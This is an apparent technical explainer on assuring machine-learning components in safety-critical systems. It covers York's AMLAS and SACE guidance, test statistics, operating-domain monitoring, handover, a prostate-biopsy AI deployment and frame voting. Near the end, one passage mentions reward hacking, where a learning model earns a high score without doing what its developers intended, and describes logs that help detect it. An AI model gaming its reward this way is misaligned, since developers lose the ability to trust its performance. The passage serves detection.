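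The bound holds only if the tests are independent and the team samples situations in proportion to how often they occur in use. Suppose a car passes 300 tests, all in full daylight, but a tenth of its driving is at dusk, when it fails in 20% of situations. Its overall failure rate is at least 2%, twice the supposed upper bound of 1%. If a team runs 30 scenarios ten times each in a simulator that gives the same result every time a scenario is repeated, it has done 30 tests, not 300. SMIRK's variations of up to 10% are only a little better than exact repeats.

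When the tests are run in simulation, the bound applies only to failures in the simulator. The real failure rate could be higher by as much as the proportion of situations in which the car passes in simulation but fails on the road. To show that this proportion is below 1%, the team would need about 300 physical runs, again drawn as they occur in use, with no case where the car fails after passing in simulation. But 300 successful physical runs would have been enough to establish the 1% bound without the simulator. The simulator is more useful later, when the team changes the software and can test it thousands of times without repeating every physical run. This works only if the change doesn't affect how well the simulator matches reality, and a new camera or a retrained detector might well affect that.

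For J6.1, a team would do best to keep two sets of scenarios. It can fill the first with difficult scenarios, with children, road workers and people at the edge of the image, to find faults. It should draw the second at random from records of real driving to estimate how often the car fails.

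## Assumptions about operation and the monitoring that checks them

Tests of the pedestrian detector support the claim that it finds pedestrians as often as it has to when the car drives by day with the camera and computer that the developers expected. These conditions are the deployment assumptions. At dusk the daylight assumption is false, so the test results are no longer evidence of whether the detector finds pedestrians often enough.

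In the AMLAS 2021 example of a daylight-only detector, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. This protects pedestrians only if someone has written down that the detector needs daylight, the car can detect the loss of light early enough, and the driver can then take over safely.

### Four kinds of assumption

| Kind | Example for the braking car | How a violation might show |
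|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The computer processes each image within 100 milliseconds | A timer on the computer |
| Surrounding system | The camera points level with the road | A motion sensor that measures tilt |
| Input distribution | The streets look like those in the training images | A light sensor, or a statistical comparison with the training data |
| Human role | The driver is paying attention | A camera that follows the driver's eyes |

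Assumptions about the surrounding system are easy to overlook because they concern parts that seem unrelated to machine learning. The camera imagined earlier sits 1.3 metres above the road, and the car estimates a pedestrian's distance from the point where their feet meet the ground. At 50 metres, that point is about 1.5 degrees below the horizontal. If the front of the car dips by half a degree under light braking and the software doesn't correct for it, the car will estimate the distance as 75 metres, even though the bounding box is still perfect.

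The list of things to log in AMLAS 2025 covers the first three kinds but doesn't mention people. In Stage 1 of AMLAS 2021, Hawkins and colleagues do tell engineers to consider human oversight when they allocate requirements, so a team may already have this information and only need to copy it into the log.

### Assumptions missing from the list

Engineers can't plan to monitor an assumption they haven't identified. For example, they won't include a light sensor in the safety case if nobody has considered darkness. A more general monitor can help because it doesn't depend on a specific assumption. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking statistically that the inputs stay close to the training data, monitoring the model's confidence in its output, and having people audit the inputs.

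These checks would probably catch a camera that supplies its colours in the wrong order, even if the log had no entry for colour order. But they have weaknesses. A network can be confident about an image unlike any it was trained on. An anomaly detector can also reject an unfamiliar image that the network handles correctly, as SMIRK's did with a road worker whom the network had found. Checks on the images also cannot detect that the driver has fallen asleep.

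### Recognising the boundary

In Stage 7 of SACE, York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues address operation outside the operational domain model (ODM), which describes where a system may operate autonomously. They ask for an argument that the system detects when it is leaving the ODM (claim G7.1), stays sufficiently safe outside it (G7.2), and is safe while crossing the boundary in either direction (G7.3).

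A system often can't measure the boundary directly and has to use a stand-in. In one SACE example, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. Its rainfall sensor is part of the automatic wipers, which switch to rapid wiping before the rain reaches that intensity, so the car treats rapid wiping as the boundary.

Simplifying a boundary can introduce errors. For example, a drone might be allowed to fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, while its software uses a simpler and lower limit of 12 km/h for wind. If that limit refers to average wind, the drone will keep flying in an 11 km/h wind with gusts of 25 km/h, which is outside its ODM.

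The boundary itself may also be wrong. To show how several conditions can interact, SACE uses the example of a vehicle that may drive in fog by day when visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 mph. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier for the example car, a vehicle that relied on its camera would have to stay below about 20 mph to stop within 10 metres. Even if it recognised the boundary perfectly, it could still drive much too fast. The speed limit should fall with visibility, unless another sensor can see through the fog.

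Engineers assess boundary recognition in four situations: when the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, and re-enters. For each, they ask whether the system could recognise the boundary too early or too late, detect a boundary that isn't there or miss one that is, or keep its conclusion too briefly or too long. Testing can only sample a complicated boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues expect simulation and analysis as well.

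On a tree-lined road at dusk, the light may cross the threshold every few seconds, and a car that switched its automatic functions on and off each time would confuse the driver. SACE suggests that the system should lean towards detecting early that it is outside its operating conditions, and then treat itself as outside for a minimum period. For example, the car might switch the functions off as soon as the light drops below the threshold, and switch them on again only after a full minute of good light.

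Setting a more cautious threshold for earlier recognition also causes more unnecessary handovers from the car to the driver, and each handover carries some risk. SACE describes an autonomous ship that may repeatedly hand control to its crew and take it back as the width of the seaway varies. It is dangerous for the ship to keep control in a channel that is too narrow, or to give it up in a wide one when the crew aren't ready.

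### Taking over in time

Drivers need much longer to take over from an autonomous car than to press a brake pedal. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering. At 50 km/h, the car covers almost 500 metres in that time.

Whether 35 seconds is too long depends on how fast the condition changes. Suppose the light halves every five minutes at dusk. In 35 seconds it falls by about 8%, so the car can allow for the delay by starting the handover when the light is still 10% above the limit. At the entrance to an unlit tunnel, the light drops within a second or two and no reasonable threshold gives enough warning, so the car would need to get the tunnel's location from a map.

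A handover may go badly even when it isn't rushed. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and drivers who seldom drive lose practice. They then have to take over in the conditions that were too difficult for the machine. SACE also warns of drivers who override a car that is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing, and of confusion over who is in control.

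SACE models changes of control using four states, defined by whether the system is inside or outside the ODM and whether it is operating autonomously. Two of the twelve transitions between these states should never happen, because in both the system starts operating autonomously outside the ODM. If the system stops operating autonomously while inside the ODM or just as it leaves, SACE rates the change as safe provided the handover succeeds in time. If it stops when it is already outside, SACE rates the change as safe without that condition. This seems to be a mistake, since a driver who takes over in thick fog needs at least as much time as one who takes over before entering it.

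When nobody can take over, the system needs what SACE calls a minimum-risk strategy. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise back into its ODM. If bad weather takes a car outside its ODM, the car might slow down or stop somewhere safe. Satellites have "safe modes", in which they point their solar panels at the sun, turn an antenna towards the ground and wait for commands. Sometimes the safest option is to keep operating autonomously outside the ODM.

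For a car with automatic braking but a human at the wheel, handover is simpler because the driver is already in control. The team must still decide whether the braking system should stay on after dark. Switching it off leaves a pedestrian unprotected if the driver overlooks them, but leaving it on means the car may brake for shadows with a lorry close behind. Daylight tests can't show which is safer, so the team needs some evidence collected in the dark to justify either choice.

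### Monitoring on the road and over the years

Paterson and colleagues call for online monitoring that checks the component against its requirements while it runs. This is hard for the braking car because the labels used in testing to show where pedestrians are don't exist on the road, so the car can't count the people it missed.

The car can count some misses indirectly. If the detector draws a box around a pedestrian in frames 1 to 5 and again in frames 8 to 10, it almost certainly missed them in frames 6 and 7. Suppose such misses normally make up 5% of the frames of tracked pedestrians. In 400 of these frames, the car should count about 20 misses, give or take 4 or 5 if the misses are independent. If it counts 40, something has probably changed; the lens may be dirty, for example. At around 20 frames per pedestrian, the car would need to pass about 20 pedestrians to detect the change,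 and more in practice because misses cluster. This monitor is useful for detecting slow deterioration, but it takes too long to detect a sudden change. It also can't count pedestrians the detector never finds.

Offline monitoring has to catch changes that make the requirements unsuitable. Suppose a city permits electric scooters. The detector may find every rider and meet its requirement, but if the engineers assumed that people cross the road at no more than 15 km/h, the decision module may react too late to a rider crossing at 25 km/h. The team could not learn this from the detector's performance. They would have to learn it from accident reports or a change in the traffic rules, and then return to the hazard analysis. Offline monitoring could also test assumptions made in deriving the requirement, such as whether misses are independent from one frame to the next.

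Neither York document explains how to run this monitoring throughout a system's life. SACE covers only work done before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say a framework for through-life assurance is still in progress. A team that uses claim G6.4, that a through-life process will manage violated assumptions, has to design that process itself. A reviewer could reasonably ask who will read the accident reports, how often, and who has the authority to withdraw the detector from use.

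### An aircraft that taxis by camera

One of the architecture diagrams in AMLAS 2021 comes from *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Asaadi, Denney and Pai. It shows an uncrewed aircraft that taxis using a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline from camera images. Asaadi, Denney and Pai express assurance as the probability that the system has a required property, such as staying close enough to that line. This probability can guide decisions during operation, so the safety case does not depend entirely on a judgement made before release.

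Denney and Pai also propose a framework for such "dynamic" safety cases. Paterson and colleagues report that Denney and Pai demonstrate it on autonomous taxiing, derive indicators and metrics to monitor, and define ways for the aircraft to recover. The reference number that Paterson and colleagues give for this work leads to a paper on prostate cancer, so readers may need to search for it by name.

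Suppose the aircraft must stay within 3 metres of the centreline and continues only while the estimated probability of doing so over the next ten seconds is at least 99%. On a clean runway the estimate is 99.9%. Where tyre marks obscure the line, it falls to 97%, and the aircraft slows down or stops. This rule is more flexible than a fixed list of permitted conditions because the aircraft can cross a few faint markings without stopping. But the estimate comes from a model that also relies on assumptions. If engineers fitted that model to dry runways, the estimate might still be 99.9% on a wet runway, even though reflections cause the network to make errors.

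Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues also study a taxiing aircraft, but they start from the controller rather than the network. They consider every sequence of outputs a network might produce and work out which sequences keep the aircraft safe. This gives a condition that any network must satisfy, which can also serve as a monitor in operation.

A much simplified version shows the idea. Let *y* be the aircraft's distance to the right of the centreline and *e* the error in the network's estimate, so that the controller receives *y* + *e*. At each step the controller steers back by a fifth of the estimated distance, and the wind can push the aircraft up to 0.3 metres further out. In the worst case, the next distance is:

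*y* − 0.2(*y* + *e*) + 0.3 = 0.8*y* − 0.2*e* + 0.3

- If the aircraft is already 3 metres out, it stays within the limit only if 2.4 − 0.2*e* + 0.3 ≤ 3, which means *e* ≥ −1.5. The network may underestimate the distance by at most 1.5 metres.
- If the aircraft is on the centreline, the same calculation gives *e* ≥ −13.5. One wildly wrong estimate does no harm.

The accuracy the network needs therefore depends on where the aircraft is, and an average error over all images could hide errors on the few images that matter. Salay and colleagues also worked back from the system to the component, but they calculated the probability of a crash. This derivation instead gives a limit that is certain to hold if the model of the controller and the wind is right.

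The simplified limit is hard to use as a monitor because the aircraft can't calculate *e* without knowing its true position. It could compare the network's estimate with satellite navigation, but if satellite navigation were always accurate to well within 1.5 metres, the aircraft could steer by it and wouldn't need the network.

### Prostate biopsies in an NHS hospital

A hospital may use a diagnostic system in ways that its developers didn't foresee. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines Paige Prostate Suite, a system already approved for sale, at one of three National Health Service (NHS) sites in England trying it out. The system labels a digitised tissue slide as benign or suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it marks the spot most likely to be cancer, shades out the unsuspicious tissue to produce a "tissue map",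 and suggests a grade. A pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

The team drew up the hospital's workflow and asked at each step what would happen if an output was missing, unwanted, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards. In one, a slide is correctly flagged as cancerous but its tissue map leaves out part of the tumour. Paterson and colleagues present this as a hazard that emerged in deployment and that nobody had identified at the design stage.

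The original paper supports the weaker conclusion that analysing the workflow made this hazard more specific. It isn't a good example of use revealing something entirely unforeseen, because Jia and colleagues describe the hazard as a refinement of a general hazard already in the developers' log, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer". The refined hazard concerns the tissue map, which is in the British and European version but not in the version approved in the United States. Their examples from real patients include a false alarm, a misplaced spot, a map that marked too much tissue and a disputed grade, but no map that marked too little.

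The same paper gives a better example. The hospital did not want the system to have access to patients' identities, so its software removes identifying details before sending a slide for analysis and reconnects the result to the patient afterwards. If that goes wrong, a pathologist could see one patient's result beside another patient's tissue, however accurate the network is. The project added a unique link for each patient's results as a control, and the team judged that this roughly offset the new risk.

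Some of the risk ratings depend on how pathologists behave. The team rated the harm from a misplaced spot as negligible because, in their experience, pathologists still found the cancer. In an earlier study, without the tissue map, one pathologist had changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the system marked a benign spot on a cancerous slide. Jia and colleagues say they would have to revise the rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the tissue carefully. This assumption about the pathologists' role is explicit, but a hospital would struggle to tell from diagnoses alone whether it still held. The hospital might have to record which parts of each slide the pathologist looked at.

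There are already signs that the system changes what pathologists do. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases from all three sites, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. In 386 cases, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before they saw the system's output. They then changed the diagnosis or grade in 21 (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected treatment. In one of the 21, the first opinion was not entirely independent of the AI, even though the pathologist recorded it before seeing the output. The pathologist had noticed a tiny suspicious area, leaned towards calling it benign and considered ordering a further test, but expected the system to flag the area if the test was needed. The system did flag it, and the area turned out to be cancer.

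The further test was immunohistochemistry, a staining method that helps distinguish cancer from benign tissue. Jia and colleagues list it among the controls against both missed cancers and false alarms. But Browning and colleagues found that cases needed it significantly less often with AI assistance. The odds ratios at the three sites were 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33. If 40% of cases needed the test without AI assistance, an odds ratio of 0.50 would mean that 25% needed it with assistance.

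Browning and colleagues count this as a benefit, and most of the avoided tests may well have been unnecessary. But the safety case relies on a check that pathologists use less once the system is in place. A hospital could find out whether the reduced use matters by staining a random sample of the slides that both the system and the pathologist classified as benign.

Such a sample would also fill a gap in the study's error counts. The study compared the system's output with the final diagnosis, which a pathologist made after seeing that output or with access to it. A cancer that both the system and the pathologist missed would count as a correct result.

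### Who does the monitoring

Monitoring a medical system well takes both the hospital, which sees the patients, and the manufacturer, which understands the model. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022), researchers held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes a system that reads mammograms, and the other makes a system that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care. The review found AMLAS suitable for healthcare but criticised Stage 6 for covering too little about routine monitoring and later changes to the model, and suggested separate stages for them. It also noted that AMLAS places most of the responsibility on the manufacturer and doesn't explicitly include the organisation that will use the system.

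The appraisal covered only two manufacturers, and one of the reviewers, Ibrahim Habli, is also an author of AMLAS. His involvement makes the criticism more convincing, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults. The University of York says the appraisal shows that AMLAS aligns closely with actual practice. That summary is a little generous, because Laher and colleagues found that neither manufacturer explicitly derived its ML safety requirements from those of the wider system.

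The manufacturers also differ in how they adapt to a new hospital. The maker of the mammogram system runs its model on data from each new site and recalibrates it if necessary, while Paige uses the same algorithm everywhere. Recalibration suits the system better to local scanners and patients, but the earlier test results then apply to a slightly different system, and AMLAS requires the team to repeat the deployment stage. With a fixed algorithm, the earlier results still apply to the system in use, but the manufacturer relies more heavily on the assumption that the new hospital's slides resemble the old ones.

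NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) calls for manufacturers to set a requirement in Stage 2 for data drift, where the data in use comes to differ from the training data over time, and to show in Stage 6 that they meet it. A model given unfamiliar data should either still make predictions or raise a safety warning. The manufacturer and the hospital have to agree on who monitors the model, who approves changes, and what happens if performance declines. If a manufacturer says it can integrate and monitor the system without the hospital's help, the guidance recommends asking for clear evidence.

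This fills much of the gap the reviewers identified, but it gives no thresholds or intervals for monitoring. It also follows the 2021 numbering, which could mislead teams using AMLAS 2025. NHS Digital places routine monitoring under G6.3 and changes to the model under G6.8. In the 2025 version, G6.3 covers integration tests and G6.8 doesn't exist, so both topics belong under G6.4. For data drift, the guidance cites S6.2 in one place and S6.4 in another. S6.2 can't be right even in the 2021 version, because it covers tests that engineers run before the system goes into use, when the data hasn't had time to drift.

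## How the component's claim enters the system safety case

A complete AMLAS safety case ends with a claim about the detector. Someone must still argue that the car as a whole is safe before it is sold, and York's guidance for that argument is SACE. Hawkins and colleagues issued version 1.1 in July 2026, four years after version 1. SACE applies to systems that can make decisions without direct human control, as the example car does when it brakes for a pedestrian.

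SACE and AMLAS number their claims separately, so SACE's G6.1 concerns hazardous failures and AMLAS's G6.1 concerns the deployed component. From here on, claim numbers without a document's name are SACE's.

### The argument for the whole car

For the braking car, the top of the SACE argument would run roughly as follows:

- G0: The car is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
- G1, supporting G0: It is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context.
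- G7, supporting G0: It remains sufficiently safe outside that context.
- G3, supporting G1: The car sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario.
- G4, supporting G3: The team has designed and developed the car to satisfy its safe operating concept.

G7 depends on recognising the boundary and handing over control in time. The detector's ordinary work comes under G4.

A hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For example, the car approaches a crossing, a pedestrian is on it, and the car keeps its speed. Hawkins and colleagues leave out whether the car has detected the pedestrian because they treat a false belief about the surroundings as a possible cause of the hazard. The same scenario can follow from a missed detection or from a correct detection and a bad decision.

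The safe operating concept defines "sufficiently safe" and sets requirements for the whole system. It may also set tighter operating limits for when something goes wrong, such as a low top speed for a shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed. The requirements describe behaviour that an observer outside the system could see, such as "The car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing". Engineers can set a time limit for the brakes only once they have a design.

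Black squares in the SACE diagrams mark where the team must separately argue for its confidence in something, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. In the simple argument given earlier for the braking car, the list's completeness was an unsupported assumption (A1). SACE requires the team to support it with an analysis of the car's decisions and a validation report, based for example on an independent review. This evidence can't prove that the list is complete, but it gives critics something specific to examine.

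### The same argument at every level

Below G4, engineers use the same pattern at each level, or "tier", of the design. For each requirement, they claim that the design at that level addresses it (G5). They can support this claim with evidence from that level (G8), with a claim that the next level down addresses the requirement (G9), or with both. If they use G9, they repeat the pattern at that lower level.

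At every level, developers also argue that the requirements preserve the intent of those above (G4.1), that the design allows the system to meet these requirements (G5.1), and that they have managed any hazardous failures the design could introduce (G6).

The table applies the pattern to the pedestrian hazard, with invented but plausible figures.

| Level | Requirement | Evidence at that level |
|---|---|---|
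| Car | At up to 50 km/h, on a dry or wet road, stop before reaching a pedestrian who is in the car's path and visible from 50 metres | Track tests with dummies |
| Perception subsystem (camera, detector and tracker) | Report the pedestrian before the car is within 30 metres | Tests with all three parts connected |
| Detector | Within 50 metres, miss the pedestrian in at most one of any five consecutive frames | AMLAS safety case |

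The 30-metre figure is based on the car's stopping distance on a wet road. Suppose the decision module and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car then slows by 4 m/s every second. At 50 km/h, it travels 4.2 metres before the brakes take hold and 24.1 metres while braking, a total of 28.3 metres.

The detector's requirement comes from the tracker, which in this design reports a pedestrian after three detections in five frames. If the detector misses at most one frame in any five, the tracker receives three detections within four frames. At 10 frames per second, the car is still more than 40 metres from the pedestrian at that point.

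In Stage 4, engineers have to explain why each lower requirement captures the intent of the one above, not just record a link between the two. Here the explanation would fail if the detector's requirement allowed one miss in five frames on average, because the misses could all involve the same person.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further York methods for deriving requirements at the level between the car and its ML components. SAUS identifies errors in the system's picture of its surroundings that could lead to a dangerous decision, such as placing a pedestrian two metres from their true position. SADA identifies decisions that would be wrong even if that picture were perfect, such as waiting to brake until a pedestrian has stepped into the lane.

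### Where the AMLAS claim attaches

The top claim of AMLAS, G1.1, is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe this claim as the link to the system's safety argument. SACE refers readers to AMLAS in one note on requirements and another on verification, but neither identifies the claim that AMLAS G1.1 should support.

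If a team puts AMLAS G1.1 directly under G9 for the perception subsystem, so that AMLAS replaces the detector's level of the SACE argument, the safety case will have no argument that the detector has the right requirements. AMLAS assumes this in A1.1, and the SACE claim that would establish it, G4.1, is in the omitted level.

It is safer to apply the SACE pattern once more, to the detector itself. The team then uses G4.1 at that level to prove A1.1, uses AMLAS G1.1 to support G8, and deals with the detector's known errors under G6. A1.1 also depends on the levels above, because if the safe operating concept is wrong, engineers can translate it correctly at every step and still give the detector the wrong requirement. Proving A1.1 therefore also requires the claims that the concept mitigates the hazardous scenarios (G3.1) and that the team has found all of those scenarios (G2.1).

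SACE needs a separate claim for each requirement, but AMLAS G1.1 is a single claim covering all the component's requirements. The combined score that Paterson and colleagues use for their stop-sign detector couldn't support separate claims about missed signs, false alarms and position, so the team would need results for each requirement.

SACE is also inconsistent about which system levels it covers. According to its introduction, it stops at subsystem requirements and leaves component requirements to other guidance. Yet Stage 4 applies to every level, and its example of a self-driving car continues down to the detection component. If the introduction is right, neither document covers the argument that the detector's requirements follow from those of the perception subsystem, even though A1.1 assumes that they do. A project should make a named person or team responsible for this argument.

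### Design and the failures it introduces

In Stage 5, the team argues that the design at each level can meet its requirements. Engineers justify their main decisions, follow a rigorous design process and have an independent reviewer check the design for errors. For a high-risk system, the reviewer may need to come from another organisation.

The design has to consider robustness, fault tolerance and runtime monitoring. Robustness means coping with situations that nobody specifically predicted, while fault tolerance means detecting and recovering from faults that engineers predicted. A runtime monitor compares the system's behaviour with set limits.

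Engineers often add redundant parts to make a system more robust, but this helps only if the parts differ. A second camera running the same detector would probably miss the same wheelchair user as the first. A different network might miss them too if its developers had trained it on the same images. Radar doesn't depend on those images, although the team would still have to show that it detects people in wheelchairs.

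Hawkins and colleagues also recommend fault-tolerance methods from conventional software. In a "recovery block", a checker tests a component's output and switches to a substitute if the output fails. This works if the detector crashes or draws impossible boxes, but not if it misses a pedestrian, because an empty road is a plausible output. In "N-version programming", the checker compares the outputs of several independently designed components. This requires a rule for what to do when the outputs differ, rather than a test for bad output.

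Stage 6 deals with dangerous things a system might do even though it meets all its requirements. Engineers can look for these with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applying a list of guidewords to each part of the design to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. The table applies some of these guidewords to the braking car. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding the last two for autonomous systems.

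| Guideword | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| More | The detector reports two pedestrians when there is one | The car brakes for someone who isn't there |
| Less | It reports one pedestrian when there are two | The car avoids one person and hits the other |
| Other than | It labels a child as a traffic cone | The decision module doesn't expect the child to move |
| Intermittent | The box appears and disappears | The tracker never collects enough detections |
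| Erroneous but credible | The reported position is 10 metres too far away | The car brakes too late |

Once engineers know which components they will use, they can examine the known ways each one fails. They respond by changing the design, restricting the system's use or adding requirements, and must repeat the analysis after a design change. For example, the anomaly detector that Borg and colleagues used in SMIRK wrongly rejected a road worker. If the engineers had applied the guide word "less" to the detector's output, they might have asked which real people it would reject.

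A weakness of Stage 6 is that the safety analysis report is itself the evidence that the team has identified all the hazardous failures, whereas Stage 2 has a separate activity to validate the list of hazardous scenarios. The team can check the report against the erroneous behaviour log from AMLAS 2021 and the detector's test results. Any dangerous error that appears in either but not in the report shows that the analysis is incomplete.

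### Back up through verification

In Stage 8, engineers gather evidence that each level meets its requirements. For the braking car, they would start with the AMLAS evidence for the detector. Next they would connect the detector to the camera and tracker and check that the subsystem reports pedestrians before the car is within 30 metres. Finally they would test whether the car stops.

The argument pattern allows a team to omit the last step, because G9 alone is enough to support G5. The team could argue, without driving the car, that it meets its requirement because every subsystem does. SACE assumes a stricter safety process, which includes verification at each level of integration.

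The braking car needs both kinds of support. A track test can reveal a delay missing from the calculations. But even 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate near 1%, as calculated earlier. Engineers can test the brakes many thousands of times on a rig, which gives much stronger evidence about that part.

Most of the changes in version 1.1 concern this stage. In the 2022 version, Hawkins and colleagues told engineers to describe and justify their tests in a verification log. Version 1.1 moves this material to a new verification plan, which also gives the required result of each test. The log now records who ran each test and when, what they did, any problems they had and how they fixed them.

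| Subject | Version 1 (2022) | Version 1.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The system passes the tests | G8.3 | G8.3 |
| The tests are sufficient | G8.4 | G8.4 |
| The testing is trustworthy | No claim | G8.5 |
| The test platform represents the real system | G8.5 | G8.6, supporting G8.5 |
| A proof shows that the specified properties hold | G8.9 | G8.7 |
| Those properties capture the requirement | G8.8 | G8.10 |
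| The mathematical model represents the real system | G8.10 | G8.11 |
| The formal analysis is trustworthy | No claim | G8.9 |

Passing the tests and having sufficient tests were already separate claims in 2022. This matters because a car can pass every test in a set that contains no wheelchair users. The new claim about trustworthiness addresses results that are misleading even if the reported test is a pass and the set of tests is sufficient. For example, the car might hit the dummy, and the testers might then adjust the camera, repeat the run and report only the second result. The log should show both runs and the adjustment.

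The plan can also help reviewers notice when the standard for passing has changed, as it did for SMIRK's limit on repeated misses. If a team commits to the required results before testing, a reviewer can find such a change by comparing the plan with the results. Hawkins and colleagues don't explicitly require the team to freeze the plan, so a project should add that rule.

The evidence for G8.6 is still weak. It comes from the plan, where engineers explain why they expect the test platform to resemble the real system. For a simulator, the explanation should include the comparison with track tests described earlier.

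The revised text also keeps some old claim numbers. It uses G8.2 for testing and G8.6 for formal verification, but in the new diagrams testing is G8.1 and formal verification is G8.2. Teams should use the numbers in the diagrams.

Both versions advise caution with formal methods and recommend combining them with testing. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model, while tests cover only some cases but can use the real system. For the braking car, engineers might prove that the decision module always sends a brake command within 0.1 seconds of receiving a report of a pedestrian in the car's path. The proof would not cover pedestrians whom the tracker never reports, so the team would also need to test the perception subsystem. Version 1.1 adds that the team must justify how its verification activities work together.

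### Who owns what

| Task | AMLAS 2021 | AMLAS 2025 | SACE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the component has the right requirements | Assumes it (A1.1) | Takes the system's requirements as an input | Stage 4, but the introduction excludes component requirements |
| Validate the computer and software that run the model | Engineers check their assumptions, but no deployment claim uses the result | Activity 16 and G6.2 | Covers the platform for its own tests (G8.6) |
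| Test the whole system | Activity 16 | Leaves it to other guidance | Stage 8 |
| Tolerate the model's errors | Erroneous behaviour log, G6.6, G6.8 and G6.9 | Covers violated assumptions (G6.4), but not errors the requirement permits | Stages 5 and 6 |
| Manage safety after release | Makes a claim (G6.7) but refers to other guidance for support | Makes a claim (G6.4), but the framework is still in progress | Excludes it |

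AMLAS 2021 and SACE both cover system tests and error tolerance. If a team combines them, the duplication wastes some effort, and each group could assume that the other has done the work. AMLAS 2025 fits SACE better, provided that someone passes the detector's known errors to the engineers working on Stage 6.

No document fully covers the period after release. G0 is the claim that the car is safe throughout its operational life, but SACE covers only the work engineers do before the car goes into use. G1 and G7 divide G0 by operating conditions, not by time, so neither covers a software update or worn brakes three years later. McDermid and colleagues list through-life safety as one of the issues that still need work. Until York publishes guidance on this, a team could limit G0 to the date of release or add a claim about monitoring after release.

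None of the documents specifies how much evidence is enough. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge this but expect worked examples to help. They also report more experience with AMLAS than with SACE, and all the applications they describe, including SMIRK and the wildfire detector, are of AMLAS. These examples therefore provide little evidence about how well the two arguments connect in practice.

SACE also requires someone else to define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation in which none of three possible standards for self-driving cars won majority support: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver.

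*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at York, addresses this question in a broader argument above SACE. The argument is "balanced" because it considers safety alongside other ethical issues such as privacy and fairness, "integrated" because it brings the social and technical arguments together, and "grounded" because it builds on established safety practice. Applying it to the braking car could mean asking whether wheelchair users get the same protection as other pedestrians. If the answer led to a separate limit on collisions with wheelchair users, engineers would have to include that limit in the safe operating concept and translate it, level by level, into another requirement on the detector.

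## Tolerating the model's errors, and the risk that remains

A pedestrian detector can meet all its requirements and still miss a pedestrian, because the requirements allow some misses. AMLAS 2021 therefore requires engineers to predict the model's errors, record them in the erroneous behaviour log, and design the car to stay acceptably safe when these errors occur.

### The error log in use

Hawkins and colleagues don't prescribe a layout for the log. For the braking car, a useful one might look like this:

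| Predicted error | How the car tolerates it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a pedestrian in scattered frames | The tracker combines several frames | The detector misses the same person in every frame |
| A pedestrian vanishes behind a van | The tracker remembers them for a few frames | The detector never found them in the first place |
| Rain blurs the image | The car slows down | The car doesn't recognise the blur |
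| The detector draws a box around a person on a poster | The car brakes gently until the radar confirms an object | The poster hangs on a metal bus shelter |

Under the guidance, engineers use the log before release to predict errors, and during operation to record what the car's monitors find, including unusual internal states of the model. It would help to record predictions and findings separately and give each error both a predicted and an observed rate. If the team predicted that the detector would draw a box around a poster once every 1,000 kilometres and it did so once every 100, the team would learn that its predictions were poor before anyone got hurt. AMLAS doesn't call for rates, so an error that happens daily can look the same in the log as one that happens once in ten years.

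A list of single errors is also too simple for some models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* extends the log to sequences of states, because a model that learns from rewards may make a series of decisions that look harmless one at a time. Such a log can help reveal reward hacking, where the model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Developers can trace a fault back to the decision just before it and may then add a "shield" that replaces the model's action with one they know to be safe. However, there may be no safe action in some situations, such as when a car has a pedestrian in front and a lorry close behind.

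### Voting over frames

In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate but can't achieve this on every frame, so the car uses the majority result from a series of frames. Hawkins and colleagues say this compensates for possible errors in any single image, but they don't say how many frames the car uses or how much this helps.

Suppose the car uses five frames, and "80% accurate" means that the detector finds a pedestrian in 80% of the frames that show one. The vote fails if the detector misses the pedestrian in at least three of the five. If each frame is an independent trial, the chance of that is:

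10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The car now misses 5.8% of pedestrians instead of 20%. With fifteen frames, it would miss about 0.4%.

But suppose the detector never detects one pedestrian in ten. To keep the average at 80%, it must detect the others in about 89% of frames. The vote then misses the first group entirely and 1.2% of the others, or about 11% of all pedestrians. Using fifteen frames reduces this only to 10%, and no number of frames can reduce it further.

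The car could instead require fewer detections than a majority. The next table shows the effect, assuming that the detector also raises an independent false alarm in 1% of frames.

| Detections required in five frames | Missed, independent frames | Missed, one pedestrian in ten never found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 10.1% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.001% |

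Requiring two detections looks like a good compromise if the frames are independent. If they aren't, the team would be accepting more false alarms with almost no reduction in misses.

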